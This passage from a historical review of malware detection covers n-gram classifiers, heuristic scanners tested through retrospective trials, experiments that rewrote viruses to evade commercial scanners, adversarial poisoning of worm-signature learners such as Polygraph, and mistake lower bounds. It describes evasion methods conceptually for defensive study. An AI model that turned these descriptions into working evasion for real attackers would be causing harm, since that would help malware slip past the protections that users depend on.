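A stricter threshold would help, but the collection was too small to confirm that it was strict enough. Even if the detector had flagged none of the 1,971 clean programs, its true false-positive rate could still have been about 0.15%, or 150 false alarms per 100,000 files. The developers would have needed to test about 300,000 clean files without a false alarm to show a rate below one per 100,000.

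### When nothing looks familiar

Schultz and colleagues considered how a virus writer might defeat their classifiers, but they reasoned from the design and wrote no malware to test this. They argued mainly that a virus writer would have to change far more of a program to evade a Bayesian classifier, which weighs evidence from the whole file, than to evade a signature, which depends on one segment. They also expected malware copied from programs the classifier had missed to improve the classifier once those programs became training data. Someone would first have to find and label the missed programs.

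The researchers acknowledged that encryption, which polymorphic viruses had used for a decade, could change many features at once. To handle this, they used a default rule that classified a program as malicious if it contained no strings from the training data.

IBM's network had the opposite default and classified a boot sector with no known trigrams as clean. It would therefore miss a completely unfamiliar virus, while the other default flags a harmless program simply because it is unfamiliar. If a new transformation removes every familiar feature, the result depends on the developer's choice of default rather than on anything the classifier has learned about the file.

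IBM's detector was on sale, so virus writers could have tested it more easily than the academic prototypes, but White's half a dozen detections do not show whether any of them tried.

### What the n-grams had captured

High scores on held-out programs did not show what the classifiers had learned. Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, pointed out that little earlier work had tried to explain this. Zak, Raff and Nicholas's *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?* summarises earlier findings that byte n-grams mostly captured readable strings and the names of imported functions, which cast doubt on whether they captured the program's instructions at all. Zak and colleagues tested this by training on separate sections of each file and comparing the results with n-grams taken from disassembled code.

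The 2001 experiment shows how a classifier could score well without learning much about malicious behaviour. Only 38 of its 3,265 malicious programs (about 1%) were in the newer Windows format, compared with 206 of the 1,001 clean ones (about 21%). A classifier would have done well on this collection by treating signs of modern Windows software as evidence that a program was clean, and the string "windows" was indeed strong evidence of this. One of RIPPER's rules flagged any program that used the Visual Basic library, which many harmless programs also use. Schultz and colleagues noted that strings are not very robust features because a program's author can easily change them.

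The large number of n-grams adds to the risk. If each of a million n-grams occurred in ten programs picked at random from Kolter and Maloof's collection, nearly 400 would occur only in malicious programs by chance. A model that relies on such coincidences is overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its training examples that will not recur elsewhere.

Testing a detector on programs from a different source can reveal overfitting. Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017), in *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, tested n-grams this way, taking them from the header of Windows programs, the part at the start that describes the file's layout. On data from other sources, 5-grams and 6-grams did considerably worse than 3-grams. Longer sequences are more specific, so they can fit one collection more closely and transfer less well to another.

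*Multifamily Malware Models* (2022) disputes the criticism that byte n-grams promote "gross overfitting", arguing that a large collection of unrelated malware is bound to blur the line between malicious and clean. Its experiments use clearly defined malware families, from which a classifier can extract distinguishing features. The two positions are compatible because they concern different grades of variant. Members of one family usually share code, so n-grams are well suited to recognising new instances of that family. A mixed collection can also contain families absent from the classifier's training data.

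Shared code probably also explains why n-gram models age slowly. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) reports that they remained effective on software up to three years newer than the training data, which fits Kolter and Maloof's result. *KiloGrams* (Raff, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) reports that even n-grams of 1,024 bytes or more helped to predict whether a program was malicious. A sequence that long matches only an exact copy, which means that much of the malware must have reused earlier code verbatim. The researchers could also turn these long n-grams into ordinary signatures for Yara, a standard pattern-matching tool.

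An n-gram feature is in effect a small signature, and the classifier learns how much weight to give each match. This lets it detect a program that contains several known fragments in a new arrangement, which a single long signature would miss. This does not help when a rewrite leaves no known fragment intact.

Companies still use these models because they are small and fast. Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Zipf-Gramming*, describe detectors that must fit in 2 megabytes and respond within 10 milliseconds, and report that byte n-grams are the only approach they have found that is fast enough. Counting n-grams across terabytes of programs had taken too much computation for them to update the models regularly. A faster counting method let them train on a larger collection, which improved the AUC on new malware by up to 30%.

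## Antivirus heuristics tested on unseen and rewritten malware, 2003–2015

While academic groups experimented with learned classifiers, antivirus companies added hand-written heuristics to their signatures to catch malware that nobody had analysed yet. One testing laboratory measured how well this worked by withholding updates from the products and testing them on malware that appeared afterwards. The best products detected most of it. Two researchers instead tested scanners on rewritten versions of viruses that the scanners already detected. The rewritten viruses behaved the same as the originals, but in the first experiment the scanners missed all of them.

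### Points and thresholds

*Heuristic Analysis*, a paper by Harley and Lee on the website of the antivirus company ESET, explains how a heuristic scanner judges a file. The scanner works through a list of rules, adds points for each suspicious trait it finds, and flags the file if the total reaches a threshold. This is a weighted sum, like the one in IBM's network for boot sectors, except that people choose the traits and the weights.

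The following invented example scores two malicious programs and two harmless ones. The points for deleting files are low because, as Harley and Lee note, many legitimate programs delete files routinely.

| Trait | New version of a known worm | Unfamiliar Trojan | Newsletter program | Text editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code resembles known malware (40 points) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File header is inconsistent (20) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
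| Program sends email itself (20) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Code is compressed (15) | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Program deletes files (5) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 75 | 40 | 40 | 5 |

With a threshold of 60, the scanner catches the worm, misses the Trojan and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 40, it catches both malicious programs but also flags the newsletter program. The Trojan and the newsletter program have equal scores, so a developer could separate them only by changing the points or adding a rule.

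The scanner can look for traits through passive analysis, which inspects the file without running it, or active analysis, which runs the file in an emulator. Active analysis is slower, as it was in the 1990s, but can reveal traits that compression or encryption hides.

Some companies turned off their most sensitive heuristics by default, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to make the product seem faster. Some advised customers to use them only where new malware was most likely to arrive, such as on a mail server. Harley and Lee found no reliable statistics on the number of legitimate programs and emails that scanners had wrongly flagged.

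Heuristics suited viruses better than other malware. A virus has to copy itself, so a scanner that can untangle the code has a definite behaviour to look for. A Trojan, which pretends to be useful, may do only things that legitimate programs also do. Harley and Lee give the example of a program that reformats a disk. It is malicious if someone has tricked the user into thinking it will play a film, but its code may be the same as that of a legitimate formatting program. Some time after early 2006, they wrote that overall detection rates had fallen dramatically since the 1990s, although heuristics had improved. They give no figures. They attribute much of the fall to malware authors who tested their programs against up-to-date scanners.

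### Testing without updates

A scanner's score on known malware is a poor measure of its heuristics, because its signatures may account for every detection. In a retrospective test, testers stop updating the product and then run it on malware that appeared afterward. This lets them test the heuristics on unseen malware without writing any themselves.

That second advantage mattered to the antivirus industry, which objected to creating malware even for tests. Harley and Lee give ethical and safety reasons, and add that virus-generating kits often produce broken files, which a scanner can ignore without error.

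The independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives published retrospective tests of leading antivirus products. For its May 2009 report, it froze 16 products in early February and tested them on malware from the following weeks. Avira had the highest detection rate, but AV-Comparatives lowered its award because of false alarms, according to Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009). Microsoft reported that its own product came second, with a 60% detection rate, and had the fewest false alarms.

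For its next test, AV-Comparatives (2009) stopped updating 16 products on 10 August. It then ran them on more than 23,000 samples from one week of that month, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009). Icrontic's *AVIRA takes crown in AV accuracy* lists the best results as 74% for Avira, 66% for G DATA, 64% for Kaspersky and 60% for ESET. Avira again missed the top award, this time because it raised 21 false alarms. Five other products detected enough samples for the middle award but received the lowest because they raised too many false alarms.

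AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) used 27,271 samples from the week after the freeze, and detection rates ranged from 11% to 63%. McAfee's scanner detected 38%. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest detection figures* (2009) reports that the scanner had scored 95.2% in the laboratory's ordinary test a year earlier, with current signatures and no online help. The gap of about 57 percentage points is only a rough measure of how much the scanner depended on updates, because the samples and the product version also differed.

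### A week or a day

In 2012 AV-Comparatives shortened the interval between the last product update and the appearance of the test malware. Companies had begun issuing updates so often that users were exposed to most new malware for a much shorter time before a signature arrived. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012), the laboratory stopped updating the products on 1 March and tested them on 4,138 malware samples that appeared around 2 March. Heuristics and generic signatures, which are patterns written to match several versions of one threat, detected between 47% and 95% of the samples before they ran, depending on the product.

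Several products scored far higher than they had in the 2010 test:

| Product | February 2010, one week of new malware | March 2012, about one day |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 59% | 90% |
| ESET | 52% | 87% |
| Microsoft | 59% | 77% |
| AVG | 34% | 77% |
| Avast | 29% | 77% |

AV-Comparatives attributed the higher scores to changes in the test, though the products may also have improved in two years. The shorter interval left less time for malware to change, and the laboratory now included only one sample of each variant. The 2009 and 2010 tests were therefore harder. A recall figure from a retrospective test means little without the length of the interval and the method of choosing samples.

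For a second stage of the 2012 test, eleven companies asked the laboratory to run the malware their scanners had missed, to see if their products would block it by its behaviour. Behaviour blocking raised Bitdefender's score from 82% to 97% and PC Tools' from 53% to 82%, but G DATA, ESET, Avira and GFI gained nothing. AV-Comparatives still preferred detection before execution, because a running program may do some damage before a behaviour blocker stops it.

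AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) reported only the combined result of both stages. Twelve products blocked between 47% and 99% of 1,463 samples, compared with 51% to 97% for the eleven products that went through both stages in 2012. Emsisoft's score depended heavily on how the laboratory counted user prompts. Its product blocked 777 samples by itself and prompted the user to decide on 667 more. The laboratory gave half credit for those 667, for a score of 76%. The score would have been 99% with full credit and 53% with none.

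The 2015 test is the latest in AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, the laboratory's list of the series.

### High recall with few false alarms

Qihoo's product had the highest heuristic recall in 2012 and also raised the most false alarms. Lowering the threshold in the invented example likewise increased both recall and false alarms. Among the other products, however, false alarms did not rise with recall.

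| Product, 2012 | Heuristic recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo | 95% | 149 |
| Kaspersky | 90% | 9 |
| ESET | 87% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 77% | 0 |
| GFI | 51% | 79 |
| AhnLab | 47% | 64 |

AhnLab's product had half of Qihoo's recall and still raised 64 false alarms, while ESET's detected 87% and raised two. Moving the threshold within one product trades recall against false alarms, but differences between products depend more on their rules. Better rules give malicious and harmless files scores that are further apart, so the developer can choose a threshold with fewer missed detections and fewer false alarms.

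Qihoo detected about 200 more of the 4,138 samples than Kaspersky, a lead of five percentage points, but it also raised 140 more false alarms on clean files. The value of that tradeoff depends on how often a user encounters new malware. Most users open clean files far more often than new malware, so the additional false alarms would probably cause them more trouble than the missed detections.

### Drift over a few days

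Retrospective tests measure drift over a few days or weeks. Like Kolter and Maloof's test on later malware, they come closer to real use than a random split of old samples. However, several of the testers' choices affect the scores.

AV-Comparatives disconnected the products from their makers' online services for the test. Companies objected that this was unrealistic. AV-Comparatives called the objection a marketing excuse, arguing that those services mostly list known malware and usually can't classify a completely new file. In June 2012, some products that relied heavily on online services still missed many of the March samples. The offline scores are therefore a fair measure of heuristics, though they may understate what a connected product would have blocked.

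Another choice was to use malware that had infected many computers. Malware that popular products block from the start rarely spreads widely, so such a collection contains more malware that those products missed. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test February 2011* (2011) warned that this could lower the scores.

It is also hard to establish that a sample is new, because one antivirus company may already have seen a file that is new to another. For the 2010 test, the laboratory consulted records that the companies shared with one another and found that some had seen certain files months or even years before others did.

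The tests also involved some deliberate evasion, because malware authors could check their programs against scanners before release and change them until particular products missed them. The laboratory did not know which samples had been changed this way or which products their authors had checked, so it could not separate the effect of evasion from that of drift. No author was working against the frozen product during the test, so a 90% score on the malware of 2 March 2012 does not mean that an author trying to evade that product would have failed nine times in ten.

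### Four rewritten viruses

Testers can measure the effect of deliberate changes alone by rewriting malware that a scanner already detects. Christodorescu and Jha did this at the University of Wisconsin in 2003, in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*. They used three commercial scanners, from Norton, McAfee and Command, and four Windows viruses, including Chernobyl, which had been most widespread in 1998.

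The rewriting program changed a virus's code without changing its behaviour. The scanner tests used only two classes of transformation, adding instructions that have no effect and changing the order in which instructions are stored. Each of the three scanners detected all four original viruses and none of the rewritten versions, so recall fell from 12 out of 12 to 0 out of 12. In one of the twelve cases, a single class of transformation was enough to evade detection.

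Twelve trials is a small sample, but the result is striking because the changes were so simple and the researchers had expected the scanners to handle them. The scanners' makers had also had years to study these viruses, whereas a frozen product in a retrospective test had received no information about the samples.

### Thousands of variants of eight viruses

In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. At the time, certification laboratories required scanners to detect every virus on a standard list of those in circulation and at least 90% of other known viruses. A scanner could meet both requirements and still miss slightly altered copies of the same viruses.

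The researchers tested updated scanners from Norton, McAfee and Sophos on eight viruses written in forms of Visual Basic, among them Melissa and Anna Kournikova. They first confirmed that the original viruses worked and that all three scanners detected them. A program then produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus by applying four classes of transformation: renaming, adding code that has no effect, reordering, and storing code in encoded form. The settings for these transformations were chosen mostly at random.

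The results varied much more than in 2003. For four of the viruses, the paper gives the share of variants that each scanner missed:

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| Melissa | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Lucky2 | 85% | 100% | 53% |
| Yovp | 56% | 100% | 38% |

These twelve figures average about 60%. No scanner did best on every virus, and McAfee's had the lowest miss rate on Melissa but the highest on Anna Kournikova. Christodorescu and Jha inferred that each product used different methods for different viruses, some precise and some heuristic. They cautioned against ranking the products by these results.

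The scanners handled renaming best and did worst on encoding and reordering, with about equally bad results on both. Failure on encoded code was understandable, since a scanner needs something like emulation to decode it. Reordering should have been much easier, because a scanner only has to follow the program's jumps to recover the execution order. The researchers concluded that the products relied on the false assumption that instructions run in the order they are stored in the file.

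Harley and Lee's objection to generated viruses also applies here, because if a transformation broke some of the variants, a scanner was right to ignore them and the miss rates are too high. Christodorescu and Jha relied on the design of the transformations to keep the variants working. The objection is weaker for the simplest changes, such as renaming, and cannot easily explain why a scanner missed all the variants of three viruses.

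The experiment was lenient on the scanners in that the program chose its variants at random, without using the scanners' responses. Even at the lowest miss rate in the table, 5%, an adversary who checked random variants against the scanner would need about twenty attempts on average to find one it missed.

### Matching the meaning of code

In their 2003 paper, Christodorescu and Jha also proposed a remedy, a detector called SAFE that compares what code does instead of how it is written. It works in four steps.

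1. SAFE breaks a program down into its instructions and maps which of them can run after which. The map follows the order of execution, so the order of storage no longer matters.
2. It labels the instructions by their effect, such as copying a value from one place to another. It marks those it recognises as having no effect.
3. An analyst describes the virus as a sequence of such effects, with placeholders for the processor's registers, the small storage locations that instructions use. The description therefore matches whichever registers a particular copy uses.
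4. SAFE looks for a path through the map that fits the description, with each placeholder standing for the same register throughout.

This is a form of normalisation, but unlike the emulators of the 1990s, SAFE does not run the program.

The researchers tested SAFE on the original and nine rewritten versions of each of the four viruses, and it detected all 40 versions. It raised no false alarms when they checked each virus against the descriptions of the others or ran SAFE on four clean programs.

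These results are less conclusive than they look, partly because the same researchers wrote both the rewriting program and the detector, so SAFE already had rules for the transformations in the test. The variants gave it only new instances or combinations of these, whereas the commercial scanners apparently faced a new transformation. Four clean programs are also far too few to measure false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean programs would still clear all four about one time in sixteen.

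SAFE was also slow, taking about 18 seconds to check the Minesweeper game that came with Windows and 16 minutes to check Apple's QuickTime Player, a file of about one megabyte. Those times don't include the time taken by the commercial tools that SAFE used to break the program down. The researchers acknowledged that some of the times were unacceptable.

To handle the substitution of equivalent instructions, the 2003 detector also needed a dictionary of equivalents, which somebody had to compile and which could never be complete. No program can identify every piece of code that has no effect, because that problem, like Cohen's, is undecidable. The 2003 work also did not address encryption.

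Christodorescu and Jha were nevertheless optimistic about the theory. Cohen's proof concerns a detector that must judge any possible program, whereas their detector starts with a known virus and looks for an equivalent sequence of instructions. They cited a 2001 proof that no general method can perfectly obfuscate every program, and took it to suggest that an adversary could not completely hide a virus's behaviour. This does not follow directly, because the proof shows that some programs will always reveal something, but not that a given virus is among them or that a detector could find what it reveals in a reasonable time.

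In the later paper *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues again attributed the scanners' weakness to pattern matching, which is based only on the form of the instructions, not their meaning.

### New malware with old code

Products of this period could thus detect most of the malware that appeared after their last update, yet miss a simple rewrite of a virus they already detected. The comparison is inexact because the rewriting tests date from 2003 and 2004 and the retrospective results from 2009 to 2015, by which time the products had changed. The companies whose scanners Christodorescu and Jha tested in 2004 were also not among the later leaders. In the 2010 retrospective test, Symantec, which then made Norton, scored 43%, McAfee 38% and Sophos 32%.

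The way people write malware probably explains much of the contrast. They borrow code from one another and release a series of slightly different versions. The Sobig worm, for example, went through versions A to F, each adding or changing small features, and its variants were widespread in the summer of 2003. A new program of this kind contains much unchanged old code, so a generic signature or a rule about resemblance to known malware can still match it. The rewriting experiments kept the virus's behavior but changed the form of its code, which those methods depended on.

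Versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 of the Chernobyl virus differ mainly in the date on which they do their damage, and one signature can detect all three. When Christodorescu and Jha rewrote the virus without changing what it did, Norton, McAfee and Command all missed it.

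## Automatically learned signatures for polymorphic worms, 2005–2008

A worm is a program that spreads across a network by itself, usually by exploiting a flaw in software that accepts connections. In 2005 experts still wrote worm signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm's release. Several research groups tried to speed this up with programs that compared copies of a worm and extracted a signature. The signature was a list of strings that an analyst could read, unlike the weights in IBM's neural network. Researchers soon showed that the method worked on polymorphic worms, then that an attacker could mislead it, and by 2008 that a mathematical limit applied to every learner of this kind.

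### Bytes that an exploit has to contain

The earliest of these programs looked for one long string that appeared in every copy of a worm, but a polymorphic worm might have no such string. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song still expected signatures to work, because a worm's author has less freedom than a virus's. A virus is a file that somebody runs, so its author can disguise every byte. A worm arrives as a message to a particular server program, and it succeeds only if the program handles the message in a way that triggers a flaw.

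Some bytes of a polymorphic worm's message have to stay the same for the attack to work. Many attacks need certain keywords of the network protocol to lead the server to the faulty code. One attack on the Apache web server, for example, had to include GET, HTTP/1.1 and two Host headers. Attacks also typically overwrite an address in the server's memory to make it jump to other code. Only a narrow range of addresses works, so the leading bytes hardly vary. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen flaws and found that attacks on nearly all of them required some constant content.

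None of these strings identifies a worm by itself. Ordinary web requests also contain HTTP/1.1, and the constant bytes of an address can turn up by chance in an uploaded file. Polygraph, the system the paper describes, therefore combines several short strings.

### Three forms of signature

Polygraph starts with network traffic that another program has sorted into a suspicious pool and a harmless pool. It extracts tokens from the suspicious pool, which in the paper's tests were strings of at least two bytes that occurred in at least three samples. It then builds a signature in one of three forms.

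A conjunction signature is the set of tokens found in every suspicious sample. It matches any message that contains all of them, in any order.

A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order. Polygraph aligns the samples and keeps what they share, so xxonexxxtwox and oneyyyyytwoyy would give "one", followed at any distance by "two". The alignment favours unbroken strings because they are much less likely than scattered bytes to appear by chance. More than half of random 1,000-byte messages contain the letters o, n, e and z in that order, with or without gaps, but only about one in 17,000 contains the word "two".

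A Bayes signature gives each token a score that depends on how much more common it is in the suspicious pool than in harmless traffic. A message matches if the scores of its tokens add up to more than a threshold, so it can match even if one token is missing. Schultz and colleagues had used the same statistical method on program files.

The researchers tested Polygraph on polymorphic versions of three real attacks. They imitated a perfect mutation engine by putting a random value in every byte that could vary. The paper lists false-positive rates for two of the attacks, measured on traffic that Polygraph had not learned from. This traffic was 125,301 web connections for the Apache attack and a million queries for an attack on BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses.

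| Signature | Apache attack | BIND attack |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 0.3279% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Token subsequence | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Bayes | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

Every signature in the table had a false-negative rate of 0% when Polygraph had at least three copies of the worm to learn from. With only two, the signature missed every other copy because it included strings that those two shared by coincidence.

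The false-positive rates for the Apache attack are rough because they come from few false alarms, with one for the token subsequence, three for the conjunction and ten for the best single string. The Bayes signature did no better than the best single string because it was in effect the same signature, since the address bytes alone scored above its threshold and the other tokens together did not.

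All the test worms were new instances. Their code differed completely from copy to copy, but they exploited the same flaw, and the signature described what exploiting that flaw required. Detecting a worm that exploited a different flaw would require a new signature.

### Samples that an adversary supplies

Polygraph's test samples varied at random, but a real worm's author decides what the samples contain. The learner builds its signature from whatever the samples have in common, and nothing in the bytes shows whether a shared string is needed to exploit the flaw or was simply added by the author. The author therefore has some control over the signature.

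Newsome and colleagues had foreseen attacks of this sort in 2005 and thought the Bayes signature would resist them. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song reported that the problem was more serious. They studied an adversary who supplies genuine, correctly labelled worm samples designed to mislead the learner. In their simulation, a million machines were vulnerable, the learner monitored 1,000 addresses, and each new signature reached every defender instantly. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines (0.5%) before the conjunction learner had the five samples it needed. With misleading samples, the worm infected 330,000 (33%).

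The Bayes learner resisted the methods that worked against conjunctions, but the researchers found another method that forced it either to block some legitimate traffic or to miss every copy of the worm. Collecting more samples did not help. Hamsa, another group's signature generator, was more robust. In one comparison, it missed 5% of copies after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70%.

An adversary who can also add harmless traffic to the suspicious pool has an easier task. Polygraph reportedly still worked when up to 80% of the pool was harmless traffic included by mistake, but Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed that a much smaller share could mislead it if an adversary designed the traffic to do so.

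Newsome and colleagues recommended research into learning algorithms with a proven limit on their mistakes, and into automatic analysis of what a sample does to the software it attacks.

### A lower bound on mistakes

In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved that the weakness extended beyond Polygraph. They used the mistake-bound model of learning, which goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). In this model, the learner receives one sample at a time and predicts whether it is malicious. It then receives the correct answer and can revise its signature before the next sample. Its performance is measured by the total number of wrong predictions, with misses and false alarms counted equally.

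Suppose the true signature is a conjunction of n critical tokens, the strings that the exploit needs. For each critical token, the adversary creates a reflecting set of r tokens, consisting of the critical token and r − 1 decoys. The adversary can make the decoys resemble the critical token in how often they occur in malicious and harmless traffic, so that every token in the set is equally likely, to the learner, to be the critical one. Choosing one token from each of the n sets gives r^n possible signatures.

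The theorem states that for any deterministic learner, meaning one that makes no random choices, some sequence of samples forces at least

n log₂ r

mistakes. For a learner that does make random choices, some sequence forces at least half as many on average, ½ n log₂ r.

The proof works by repeated halving. Each step uses a sample that contains half the tokens of one reflecting set and all the tokens of the other sets. The sample is malicious if the critical token is in the included half and harmless if it is not. Both answers are consistent with all the earlier samples, so whichever one the learner predicts, some possible signature makes it wrong. That mistake rules out half of the set, and the same step works on the remaining half. A set of r tokens allows log₂ r halvings, so n sets allow n log₂ r mistakes.

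An adversary who knows a deterministic learner's program can calculate all its predictions in advance and pick the signature that makes them all wrong. A learner that chooses randomly prevents this, but each of its predictions still has an even chance of being wrong, which is where the factor of one half comes from. The same factor applies if the flaw, rather than the adversary, determines the signature, as long as the learner has no information that makes one possible signature more likely than another.

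### A case with eight tokens

Suppose an exploit needs two tokens, one from the set A, B, C, D and one from the set E, F, G, H. Then n = 2 and r = 4, so there are 16 possible signatures, and the bound is 2 × log₂ 4 = 4 mistakes.

| Tokens in the sample | Prediction | Correct answer | Signatures still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and all of E–H | Malicious | Harmless | 8: C or D, with any of E–H |
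| C and all of E–H | Harmless | Malicious | 4: C, with any of E–H |
| E, F and all of A–D | Malicious | Harmless | 2: C, with G or H |
| G and all of A–D | Harmless | Malicious | 1: C with G |

If the learner had predicted the opposite in any row, a different signature would have made that prediction wrong. After the fourth mistake, only one signature remains, and the learner makes no more errors.

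The bound grows slowly and is only 50 mistakes for five critical tokens with 1,024 candidates each. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which adjusts the weight of each token after a mistake, comes fairly close to it, with an upper limit of about n(log r + log n). Whether 50 mistakes are tolerable depends on how many machines the worm infects between them. In the 2006 simulation, the worm infected about 1,000 machines for every sample that reached the learner, so 50 misses in a row would have meant about 49,000 infections.

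Venkataraman and colleagues also proved much higher bounds for learners that may make only one kind of mistake.

| Learner | Bound | n = 2, r = 4 | n = 5, r = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May make both kinds of mistake | n log₂ r | 4 | 50 |
| May never raise a false alarm | n(r − 1) | 6 | 5,115 |
| May never miss an attack | r^n − 1 | 15 | About 10^15 |

To avoid every false alarm, a learner has to require all the tokens that might be critical, and each miss may eliminate only one decoy. If it must instead avoid every miss, it has to flag any sample that fits any remaining signature, and each false alarm may eliminate only one of the r^n possible signatures. Malicious samples are more informative than harmless ones. Makers of detectors usually insist on very few false alarms, which moves them away from the lowest of the three bounds.

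### Ways around the bound

The theorem holds however sophisticated the learner is, even if every label is correct. The learner does not have to produce a conjunction, so the theorem also applies to neural networks. The adversary has to know which features the learner uses, but not exactly how its makers tuned it.

The bound depends on the decoys. A defender can run each suspicious message on a monitored copy of the server and observe which bytes trigger the flaw. A decoy triggers nothing, so each reflecting set shrinks to one token, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the bound falls to zero. The antivirus emulators of the 1990s also worked by running the suspect code. *Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2006) applied emulation to network traffic.

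The lower bound on mistakes is also weaker when attacks differ clearly from normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues measured this with an overlap ratio d, the fraction of the true signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If the signature has ten tokens and only five of them appear together, d is 0.5. If a deterministic learner adds up weighted features and has to be right only about attacks and harmless messages that regularly occur, the bound is log r to the base 1/d. In the ten-token example with r = 1,024, this is 10 mistakes instead of 100. Because this is a lower bound, it does not guarantee that any learner can make as few as 10 mistakes.

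### Two million decoders

In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues studied shellcode, the code that an exploit injects into a server. Polygraph did not rely on this part of the attack. (Yingbo Song, the first author, is not the Dawn Song who worked on Polygraph.) Like a polymorphic virus, polymorphic shellcode carries its own decoder, typically 30 to 50 bytes long.

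The researchers produced 10,000 decoders with each of six mutation engines. They scored each engine by how widely its decoders varied and how much they differed from one another, on a scale where completely random bytes score 1. ADMmutate scored 0.91, Clet 0.63 and the weakest engine 0.07. A signature could still match Clet's decoders despite the fairly high score, because all of them contained the same distinctive nine-byte string.

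Song and colleagues also searched for ten-byte sequences that behaved like simple decoders, to find out what future engines might produce. They generated candidates with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones, and ran each in an emulator to check whether it rewrote bytes close to itself. After several weeks the search had found about two million different sequences and showed no sign of running out. Their bytes were spread almost evenly over all possible values, which left few patterns for a statistical model of malicious bytes to learn. Song and colleagues concluded that covering 30-byte decoders could take on the order of 2^240 signatures, and that trying to model malicious content led to an endless arms race.

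The figure of 2^240 is the number of all possible 30-byte strings, most of which are presumably not decoders. The two million sequences found are only about one in 6 × 10^17 of the possible ten-byte strings, so the search shows that such sequences are widely scattered, but not how common they are. All two million satisfied a single rule about behaviour, checked in an emulator, because the search kept only sequences that did. This does not measure the rule's recall on real attacks, but it does show that code with no common byte pattern can be described simply by what it does.

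The result counts against systems that need a recognisable decoder. It doesn't contradict Polygraph's result, because Polygraph took its signatures from the exploit and treated the decoder as random.

### Modelling normal traffic

Song and colleagues proposed modelling normal traffic instead. They argued that a single site's traffic is regular and well defined compared with the almost random range of possible attacks. An anomaly detector learns what the site usually receives and flags anything else. It needs no examples of attacks, so a new transformation should be no harder to detect than an old one, as long as the result looks unusual.

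But normal traffic changes too, and new harmless messages look as unusual as attacks. The researchers' solution was to send unusual messages to an instrumented copy of the server, which would process them and determine whether they were attacks. A false alarm would then only delay a harmless message. If a site received a million messages a day and 1% were unusual, the copy would have to process 10,000, which is feasible for a machine but not for an analyst.

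Attackers can also imitate normal traffic. In a simulation, Song and colleagues made working shellcode resemble a given traffic profile closely enough to pass a detector based on byte frequencies. They supplied the correct profile, which a real attacker would have to estimate. However, they acknowledged that different sites may have similar traffic, so an attacker could prepare the imitation elsewhere, and they recommended keeping each site's profile secret.

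Imitating normal behaviour is even easier on the command line, where intruders can use the same built-in programs as administrators. A model of normal command-line behaviour needs the account, machine and time as well as the command's text. Such a model is better suited to detecting heavily obfuscated commands because most of them look unusual, although many are harmless.

### From exploits to commands

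The theorem assumes that every attack contains the same critical tokens. This is reasonable for a worm, because only certain bytes trigger the server's flaw. A shell accepts many more ways of writing the same command, and a version built from environment variables may share no token with the original. Command text may therefore have no true signature in the theorem's sense, unless a normaliser first reconstructs what the shell will run.

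Venkataraman and colleagues note that lower bounds on mistakes for conjunctions imply lower bounds for more complex signatures, so classifiers that have to learn more complicated patterns face these limits too. They also show that the mistakes eventually stop, but this result assumes a fixed target, a learner that can change, and feedback on every mistake. Analysts rarely discover which commands a classifier has missed, so it receives few corrections. If its developers never retrain it, it can repeat the same mistake any number of times.

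Developers of command classifiers have an advantage over Polygraph because they can write their own training examples, while Polygraph had to learn from whatever the worm's author sent. The varied templates that Trizna and colleagues used made it harder for their classifier to mistake an address or a file name for an essential part of the attack. In the theorem's terms, the variety removed decoys and so reduced r. Adversarial training, which adds evasive variants to the examples, can do the same. Both methods remove only the decoys that the developers thought to vary.

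The size of a reflecting set also depends on what is built into the learner. If a normaliser removes the carets that cmd ignores before a classifier's features are extracted, those carets cannot serve as decoys. A classifier that works on the raw text has to learn from examples that the carets are irrelevant.

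## Machine-learning antivirus under drift and deliberate evasion, 2018–2026

By 2019 some companies sold antivirus products built around a learned classifier instead of signatures. Such classifiers can detect more than 90% of the malware that appears in the weeks after their training, but they become less accurate as malware changes. They are also vulnerable to deliberate evasion. In 2019 two researchers needed about a week to get most of their test malware past a commercial product.

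### From a file to a score

A static classifier examines a program file without running it. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe a typical one in *EMBER2024*. They trained it on 2.6 million files from one year and tested it on 606,000 files from the following twelve weeks. Half of the files were malicious.

Software first converts each file into 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, details from the headers, the library functions the program requests, matches for 76 text patterns, and details of any digital signature. Many of these numbers summarise the whole file, whereas the n-gram detectors of the early 2000s recorded which fragments a file contained.

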